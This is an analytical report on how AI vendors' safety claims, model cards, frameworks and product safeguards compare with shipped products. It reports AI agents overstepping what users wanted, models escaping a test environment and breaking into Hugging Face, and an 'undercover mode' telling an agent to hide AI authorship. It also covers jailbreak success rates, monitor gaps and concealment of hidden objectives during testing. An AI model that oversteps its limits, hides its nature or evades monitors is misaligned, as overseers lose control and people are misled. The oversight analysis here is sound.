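# Checking AI vendors' safety claims against the products they ship

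## What vendors claim about safety, and what a shipped AI product consists of

A safety claim is an AI vendor's public statement that a product has a protective feature, reaches a stated level of safety, or went through a stated safety process. Vendors make these claims on marketing pages, in help documentation, and in model cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A system card describes the same things for the model and the product around it. A safeguard is any part of a product that serves to prevent harm, such as a trained refusal, a filter, a permission prompt or an age setting.

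Most people who rely on vendors' safety claims cannot see the evidence behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that third-party assessments mostly draw on public information and publicly accessible products. That material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The companies that build the underlying models are also disclosing less. Their average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier.

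### Five types of claim

Safety claims require different kinds of evidence to confirm. The simplest claim is that a safeguard exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" by outside customers. The monitor looks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions. A single recorded intervention would confirm that the monitor exists, but not that it covers every customer.

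A second type of claim gives a rate, which depends heavily on how the tester counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two figures for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent reads. On OpenAI's internal test, the model withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query. On 1,810 attacks curated by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%. Both figures can be right, but a buyer who sees only the first will think the model is more resistant to attack than a buyer who sees only the second.

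Other claims are about a process. OpenAI reports that four private firms searched Astra for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and found none that met its severity criteria. HubSpot, a business software company, names the firm that ran a penetration test (a simulated break-in) on its Breeze agents. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test, so a customer can learn almost nothing about the product from HubSpot's claim, even if it is true.

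The hardest type of claim to confirm is that a dangerous property is absent. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept behavioral tests as sufficient to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias, but not to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. Astra never attacked a planted decoy in one test, and OpenAI similarly concedes that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

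Finally, a vendor may claim to comply with a rule or framework. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework, and its leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The system card summarizes an internal report behind that judgment, so outsiders see only part of the reasoning. HubSpot cites outside standards such as SOC 2, which covers a company's controls over customer data and does not test how an agent behaves.

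### The layers of a shipped product

Customers of a hosted service always get the model as part of a product with several layers, any of which may contain a safeguard.

| Layer | What it does | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numerical parameters that training produces, trained refusals included | Everything, if the developer releases open weights; otherwise only the effects |
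| System prompt | Standing instructions that the vendor gives the model before the user's first message | The text, if the vendor publishes it or someone extracts it |
| Classifiers | Separate models or programs that screen inputs and outputs and can block them | Some of the blocks, seldom the rules or thresholds |
| Surrounding software | The app, its tools, its permission checks and its links to other services | The source code, where the vendor opens it; otherwise behavior |
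| Default settings | The state of the product before the customer changes anything | The settings on the outsider's own account and plan |
| Server-side switches | Feature flags and other controls that the vendor operates remotely, sometimes for some users only | Effects on the outsider's own account |

The upper layers can matter as much as the weights. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's approval. In adversarial workplace tests, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol produced unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Testing Sol alone would therefore give a failure rate more than double that of Sol as users normally receive it. The policy made less difference for Astra (3.4% against 3.0%). In the same card, OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks with the production classifiers removed, which isolates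 the model's own refusals but does not measure the product.

An outsider usually cannot examine these layers separately. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter separately from the system behind it. Even the bottom layer, the model, may vary. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found that ChatGPT's app served a different model from the one they had tested through OpenAI's developer interface.

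Server-side switches can make testers' results unrepresentative. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it judges to be higher risk. A researcher who spends a week asking for dangerous material may well be placed in that group, and would then be testing a more cautious product than ordinary customers get. Open source code only partly helps. Of the 30 agents in the Agent Index, 23 were fully closed. The other seven came with an open framework or harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, but that code does not show what the vendor's servers do with a request.

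### Four ways claim and product part

The vendor may never have built the safeguard. Documents alone rarely establish this, because a vendor can build a safeguard without describing it. Staufer and colleagues therefore wrote "none found" where they could find no public information and reserved "none" for confirmed absence. Nine of the 30 agents they studied had no documented guardrails, but may have had undocumented ones.

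A safeguard can be off or limited for some users. OpenAI does not apply Astra's misalignment monitor in its Chat Completions interface for developers because, it says, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. In another interface, certain requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI discloses both limits in the system card but not in the short overview, which refers to "all tool-using inference".

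A safeguard can also be weaker than the vendor stated. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of one set of dangerous actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. A higher rate is expected on harder tasks, so the result suggests a limit on where Anthropic's figure applies and does not prove that Anthropic misreported it.

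A product can also change after its vendor has described it. In March 2026, Anthropic called frequent requests for human approval "a safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By late August, that was no longer the default on several of its plans. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

None of these gaps by itself makes the vendor's claim false. A false claim states something definite that was untrue when the vendor made it, but some claims are too vague for any test to show that they are false. For example, OpenAI writes on its product page that Astra "waits for your input on consequential decisions", but doesn't list there which decisions count. If Astra bought a plane ticket without asking, OpenAI could answer that the purchase was not consequential, and the tester would have no text to cite against that answer.

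A wrong figure can also be an honest error. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, and it recorded the correction in the card's change log. Whether a wrong figure began as a mistake or a deception depends on what employees knew at the time, which product testing cannot show. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproducibly check it or if it goes further than the structure of its evidence supports, though such a claim may still be true.

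### Levels of access

Anyone can read what a vendor publishes. The next level is black-box access, in which a person chooses the inputs and observes the outputs, as any subscriber can. The level after that is partial access to internals, commonly called "grey-box" access, but sources define this term differently. Casper and colleagues use it for a limited view into the model, such as some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or the probabilities behind its word choices. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, the system prompts in force and records of an agent's actions, but not the weights; the typical holder is a business that deploys another company's model. The grey-box access that OpenAI gave its four red-teaming firms was a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. A claim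 that independent experts tested a product with grey-box access could mean any of these.

White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights and activations and train it further. They can then run stronger attacks and search for abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. The remaining level is access to company records and staff. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results, and Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and staff interviews.

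Each of these levels of access can miss something that another reveals. Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor with complete white-box access still cannot evaluate a developer's methods or training data without the records. Open weights leave out the hosted service's classifiers and switches. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that employees, who have the deepest technical access, can miss failures that surface only in ordinary use.

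### One claim taken apart

The claim that "the agent asks permission before risky actions" means different things for different products. In the Agent Index, some command-line agents asked for confirmation for file edits and commands, while some browser agents did so only at steps such as logging in or paying. Claude Code is a good worked example because Anthropic has published enough detail to divide the claim into testable parts.

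The first part of a shipped product is its version. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a product that by default asked users before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) then announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. According to Anthropic's online documentation in late November, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. The earlier claim was fair in the spring but no longer describes the default well. In auto mode, the classifier generally blocks a dangerous action without asking anyone, and the ordinary permission prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

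The default setting depends on more than the version. If an organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode, where the agent asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Sessions also start in Manual when Anthropic temporarily turns off auto mode from its servers. A settings file or a startup flag can override the default. Any customer can check the default by opening a new session and reading the status bar, provided they record the version, plan, provider and date.

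Anthropic lists the actions it considers risky, and a command in the product prints the full rules. The classifier blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and running scripts that the agent downloads and executes in one step. Most file edits inside the project folder go through automatically without being sent to the classifier. The rules have changed since Anthropic's engineering article, which gave pushing code directly to the main branch as an example of a blocked action. According to the November documentation, the classifier allows a push to any branch of the current repository, including the default branch, unless the content breaks another rule. A user can add a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that it can lapse if the software compresses the conversation and drops that message.

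The failure rate is the least certain part of the claim, although it has the most data behind it. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them, and with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor plant one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is decent evidence that asking users for approval protects them less than the original claim implies, especially as users approve 97% of real prompts. But the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more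 care, and Anthropic wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

None of these rates describes the product in general. The classifier behind the 17% figure ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, but the November documentation names Sonnet 5 as the default. Anthropic now runs the check on its own servers for many sessions, so the version number on a customer's machine may not identify the classifier that judged an action. Outsiders can run their own trials but cannot rerun the 52 employee sessions. A testable version of the claim would be, for example, that Claude Code version 2.1.283, on a given date and on a Pro plan with no settings changed, stops at least a stated share of the actions on Anthropic's published list during tasks the tester chooses.

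## Comparing model cards and safety frameworks with the release

The easiest way to check a vendor's safety claims is to compare its model card and safety framework with what it released. Anyone can check whether the card was out when the product launched, whether it covers the version on sale, whether its evidence supports its conclusion, and whether the company followed its safety framework. Dates and version names usually answer the first two questions. The last two take close reading, and in the best-documented dispute so far, OpenAI and its critics read the same table and disagreed about what it required.

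### Timing and version

Several well-known models had no model card or system card when they were released in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. The delay probably mattered most for Grok 4, because customers had been using it for weeks before xAI announced in August that it might have dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards (Zach Stein-Perlman, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, 2025).

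OpenAI and Anthropic have since published cards on the day of major releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) came out on February 5, 2026, with the coding model it describes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day with a 212-page card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), wrote that OpenAI's card was 33 pages long and complained about how much it left out.

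Updates to an existing product are harder to check because the vendor decides whether a change is big enough to need new tests. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, an extended reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any such evaluations.

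Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives The Midas Project's account of its exchange with Google. Google's spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google's additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

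That inference is plausible but unproven. A mode that reasons for longer can raise a score without any change to the weights, and the 31.1% was the ordinary model's score. But Google's first answer doesn't resolve the question either, because the company's commitment depends on performance regardless of the underlying model, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. The additional evaluations may well have met the commitment, but Google launched the update with what Mowshowitz called "zero safety discussions", so customers had to rely on the spokesperson's statement about those evaluations.

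Even a card published on time may describe something slightly different from the product. Two outside firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The red teamers who attacked OpenAI's safety monitor worked with earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-thinking and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also changed the monitor's configuration during the tests and later updated the policy that defines a violation. OpenAI disclosed all of this and wrote that newer models would probably not change the results significantly. That is reasonable to expect of a monitor that works separately from the model, but readers cannot confirm it.

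The product also changed quickly after launch. Within days OpenAI was offering GPT-5.3-Codex inside other companies' coding tools, and it released a faster variant, Codex-Spark, which Mowshowitz took to be a distinct model. Some cards disclose such gaps. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) credits OpenAI's card for its older o1 model with warning that final parameters and system prompts could make the product perform differently from the version tested.

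### From test result to conclusion

Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, has made the most sustained criticism of how companies draw safety conclusions from their tests. A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards would contain that ability. When assessing the risk of biological weapons, the companies relied on the first argument until about May 2025. Stein-Perlman had objected before then that their evaluation reports did not support it. The companies said that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro lacked dangerous biology capabilities, but Stein-Perlman points out that models were generally scoring at or above human level on biology tasks. On one virology test, frontier models outscored almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties.

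A high score on such a test does not prove that a model could help a beginner make a weapon, since laboratory work requires skills that written questions do not measure. But a company that reports expert-level scores and concludes that the danger is absent needs to explain what result would have changed its mind, so that readers can tell whether the test affected the decision.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then began to say that their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities and that safeguards kept them from being misused. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, though not a complete argument for safety. He found that Google DeepMind had not even specified that its classifiers block bad outputs. xAI wrote that its models refused almost all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman reported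 that Grok did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He acknowledged that xAI might have intended narrower safeguards. DeepMind gave no justification for its claim that it had reached a modest level of security for its model weights, but he accepted the claim because he considered it entirely credible for a company like Google.

Readers can trace one claim in the GPT-5.3-Codex card back to its evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that people might find new universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across many prohibited requests, after release. It considered this risk "sufficiently minimized", primarily because such jailbreaks would be challenging to discover. Part of the evidence is a red-teaming campaign against the safety monitor, in which participants spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks. That average of about one every 230 hours suggests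 that they are hard to find.

Two other results in the card weaken the claim. OpenAI observed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups reported none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a single-message universal jailbreak in about 10 hours of manual work. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests. The evidence supports the claim for casual attackers but not for skilled ones, whom OpenAI presumably most needs to stop.

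OpenAI also based its conclusion on its account monitoring, which it expected to catch people who succeeded with a jailbreak. The monitoring has many chances to catch an attacker who needs dozens of attempts. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the model's responses that it should have flagged. But OpenAI doesn't report how often account enforcement stops a persistent attacker. That evidence may exist, because the card is a public summary of an internal report and OpenAI withheld details that could help attackers.

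Samadi compared eight release documents from four companies and found them stronger where an outside reader can follow the reasoning from test to threshold, safeguards, remaining risk and release decision. For example, Meta's Muse Spark report rated chemical and biological risk before and after safeguards, so a reader can see how much the conclusion depends on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o scorecard reduced its findings to labels such as "medium", which readers may remember without the test behind them. Samadi also warns that a very long report can make readers confident before they understand its limits. A well-argued model card is easier to challenge, but the company still supplies the figures.

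### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The same card led to the first public test of whether a company had broken its own safety framework under California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, which it defines as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could do this, but wrote that it could not rule out High capability and would take precautions. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's indicator tests. On one of them, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor.

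According to a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High cybersecurity capability requires strong security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning large-scale use by OpenAI's own staff. Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

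The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without those misalignment safeguards. Its best evidence was OpenAI's own statement in the card that it monitored internal use of the model only asynchronously, so the monitoring could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguards report for internal deployment would require. OpenAI did think the monitoring gave some sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

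OpenAI denied any violation. In the model card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. The company said it was "confident in our compliance".

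The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column of the 2025 framework that describes the risk, but the column that lists the requirements has no such condition. Another table includes a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are adequate. This suggests that OpenAI would have to prove a lack of autonomy as part of meeting the requirement, and could not treat the requirement as never having applied. A third table gives OpenAI some support. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any area, and the autonomy condition would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough by itself.

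OpenAI's critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed and thought the stricter policy was the right one. He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the matter further and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Gallagher reports that Adler considered the language unambiguous.

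Stein-Perlman's earlier writing is useful because it predates the dispute, so he had no position in it to defend. In April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he described cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind, which matches the critics' reading. Later that year he wrote that the trigger for OpenAI's safeguards against a misaligned model was "ambiguous". The critics' reading is more natural, but the text is less clear than they suggest.

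Mowshowitz also argued that even if OpenAI is right that the safeguards apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the company could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, which measures work at a command line. The model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI also wrote in the card that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

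However, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and it failed the hardest scenarios in OpenAI's own simulations. The evidence therefore left the question of autonomy open. This is a weakness in OpenAI's position, because the company had treated the same kind of uncertainty about cyber capability as a reason to apply safeguards, but treated uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to apply them.

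The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not comment on, or even confirm or deny, any investigation. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and reports that he asked where the safeguards were. But the incident does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, because the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model.

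OpenAI had promised in the card to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. By August it was preparing a new version, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it had also paused its largest planned frontier training run while it strengthened safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists alignment testing and close monitoring among the company's measures for internal deployment. OpenAI has thus moved toward the protections its critics wanted, but this doesn't establish that its framework required them in February.

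### Numerical limits and changing rules

A numerical threshold should make a framework easier to check, but a case involving xAI shows that a vendor can still dispute whether the threshold applies. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That satisfies the rule, but a result so close to the limit is little evidence that the model is meaningfully more honest than one that fails.

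A company can also stay in compliance by changing its framework. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it could not meet the safeguards that a dangerous capability required. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it had also published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law. That document contains risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Whether Anthropic followed its framework therefore depends on which document is meant and which version was in force on the release date.

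Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described the incentive behind such changes. He says the old framework created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, because the alternative was to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, his account is a reason to take particular care when reading any company's finding that a model falls just below a threshold.

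### What the indexes grade

Most buyers will not read hundreds of pages of model cards and safety frameworks, but three indexes summarize parts of them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Agent Index, both introduced earlier, are mainly about disclosure. The AI Safety Index, from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, grades companies on their safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers assigned grades for the July 2026 edition across 37 indicators in six categories.

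| Index | What it grades | Sources of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) | How much developers disclose about how they build their main models and how people use them, on 100 indicators | Company submissions and public documents | Average of about 41 out of 100; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| AI Agent Index (2025) | What information is available about each agent's design, abilities and safety; no overall grade | Public documents and correspondence with developers | No published internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents |
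| AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Reviewers' opinion of each company's safety practices | Mostly public policies, research, reporting and disclosures, plus a company survey | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

The average transparency score has fallen since the previous edition, but the 2025 edition also introduced new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not measure only changes at the same companies.

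The AI Safety Index depends more on its reviewers' views. They marked down Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Readers can check that finding by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. Scoring existential safety, the category in which the companies did worst, requires more judgment, and the panel included prominent researchers who share the institute's concern about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral objected that the approach penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add safety controls suited to their use. This is a fair point about who installs the controls, but the model still lacks them if a customer doesn't add any.

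A disclosure score cannot show that a company's disclosures are true, because assessors check whether the information is available and do not repeat the tests. OpenAI corrected Astra's misconfigured HealthBench scores in September, but it would have received the same credit before and after the correction on an indicator for publishing medical test results. The AI Safety Index goes beyond disclosure, but its reviewers also work mostly from what companies publish. Finding such an error requires rerunning the test or inspecting the records, as the research organization METR has partly done in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

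Being candid can also leave a company worse off than staying silent. The Midas Project could make its case about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published a specific requirement and then admitted that its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but observed that enforcement in this case would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. If OpenAI had published a vaguer framework and a shorter card, its critics would have had much less to compare.

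## Reading the source code and the system prompts

With only a model card, readers have to take the vendor's word for some things they could check in the source code. The code can show whether a safeguard exists, whether it is on by default and who can switch it off. It can also show whether the program itself enforces a rule or only passes it to the model as an instruction, which the model may fail to follow.

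*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. It reports that OpenAI's Codex includes a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and networks that a command can reach. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has no such limits built in, although users can run it inside an environment that supplies them. Hermes also blocks twelve patterns of destructive command, even after the user has turned off approvals. A customer could discover these blocks by testing Hermes, but could not be sure from testing alone that nothing overrides them.

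The code of OpenHands, an open-source agent, contains several kinds of risk check. One instructs the model to rate the danger of its own next action. Others compare the command with fixed patterns and don't involve the model. A vendor could truthfully advertise either kind as a risk check, but only the fixed patterns are certain to give the same answer every time.

Careful readers of code still make mistakes. Between the April and July 2026 editions of their study, Barbaste and colleagues discovered that they had misidentified the language of Codex's permission rules. They had also overlooked a memory feature in the version they examined of another agent, OpenClaw. It is therefore easier to confirm that a large codebase contains a safeguard than that it lacks one.

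### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program customers receive to the original code. The file exposed about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. In Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, an Anthropic spokesperson called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

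Anthropic tried to limit the spread of the code. According to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), the code-sharing site GitHub acted on a takedown notice against a network of 8,100 repositories. A day later Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but one repository and 96 copies of it. By then thousands of developers had read the code, and some had compared it with Anthropic's public descriptions.

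Claude Code is a favorable case for such a comparison. Staufer and colleagues chose it as the sample entry for their AI Agent Index because it was well documented, with no field marked "none" or "none found". Anthropic had also published a detailed engineering article about auto mode six days before the leak. *Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code*, by a developer named Trevor, compares that article with the code.

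| Feature | Anthropic's description | The leaked code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of permission checks in auto mode | Safe tools and user rules first, then edits inside the project, then a classifier for everything else | The same stages, according to Trevor | Agree |
| Sandbox | Available, but the user has to turn it on | Opt-in, according to Barbaste and colleagues | Agree |
| Repeated refusals | Control returns to the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | A counter that brings back prompts after a set number, according to Barbaste and colleagues | Agree |
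| Remote switches | Absent from the March article; later documentation describes some of them | Flags for the classifier and auto mode, according to Trevor | Differed in March, closer now |
| Undercover mode | Absent from the March article | Instructions to hide AI authorship, for Anthropic's staff | Found only in the code |

The code supports Anthropic's claim that a layered permission system exists, but it can't be used to check the error rates Anthropic published for the classifier, because those depend on a model that runs elsewhere. Trevor took the 0.4% figure for wrongly blocked actions from Anthropic's article.

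Anthropic's launch post for auto mode was less exact than the engineering article. It said that under the default at the time, "every file write and bash command asks for approval" (Bash is the program that runs typed commands). Anthropic's current reference pages say that a set list of commands that only read information, such as those that display a file or list a folder, run without a prompt in every mode, with some exceptions. The difference is small and probably harmless, but "every" is too strong for the product Anthropic documents now.

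### Who can switch the safeguards off

For anyone relying on Claude Code's safeguards, Trevor's most important finding was that the program retrieves feature flags from Anthropic's servers for a particular user, organization or test group. One flag controls whether the auto-mode classifier is active. Another makes auto mode available, optional or unavailable, and a third can block particular versions of the program. Anthropic could therefore change the safeguards on a customer's machine without releasing a new version.

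Trevor considers this a reasonable way to run such a product, since Anthropic can tighten the classifier for everyone as soon as it learns of a failure. He found no sign that Anthropic had used the flags to weaken a safeguard. He is concerned that a company may need to explain exactly which safeguards protect its production systems from an agent, when the vendor can change some of those safeguards.

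Anthropic has since documented some of this. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, a session starts in Manual mode if the program has not fetched its feature flags or if Anthropic has turned auto mode off from its servers. In both cases, more actions need human approval. The documentation gives less assurance about changes to the classifier itself, which could make it more lenient as easily as stricter.

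Trevor's conclusion that a customer's local settings are an input to Anthropic's system "rather than the final word" is too sweeping for deny rules, in which the user names an action the agent may not take. Anthropic says the program checks deny rules before it consults the classifier and applies them in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. But it warns that a deny rule for a command covers only the form in which Claude usually writes it. Anthropic tells users to turn on the sandbox if they want a firm limit on file or network access.

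Users can also change the safeguards by choosing a different mode at startup, and an organization's administrator can make auto mode or the prompt-skipping mode unavailable. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the settings stored with a project cannot put a session into either of those modes, which protects a developer who downloads a stranger's project.

None of this shows how people use the product. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. Someone reading the March code could tell that the prompts were on by default, but not how often users had turned them off.

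### Unreleased features and undercover mode

The leaked files also contained features that customers did not have. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked* counts 44 flags for finished but unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working when the user is idle. These flags differ from the remote switches because Anthropic sets them when it builds the program, and the build process removes the disabled code from the copy customers install. The source map still made that code readable. A safeguard found in leaked source may likewise be missing from the product.

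Undercover mode was the most controversial of these discoveries. When Claude Code works on a public software project, this mode adds instructions to the system prompt to leave out Anthropic's internal codenames, unreleased version numbers and "any mention that you are an AI". The wording shows that Anthropic wanted to prevent leaks of company information, but the instructions also cover the ordinary credit line from which a project's maintainers would learn that an AI had helped write the code.

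According to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked*, the mode is for Anthropic employees, and the build process removes employee-only code from the public version, although Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes the mode as though it applied whenever someone used the tool on public code. Employees cannot turn the mode off, and it stays on if the program can't determine whether a project is internal. The evidence therefore concerns Anthropic's conduct toward open-source projects and doesn't show that the company hid AI authorship on behalf of its customers.

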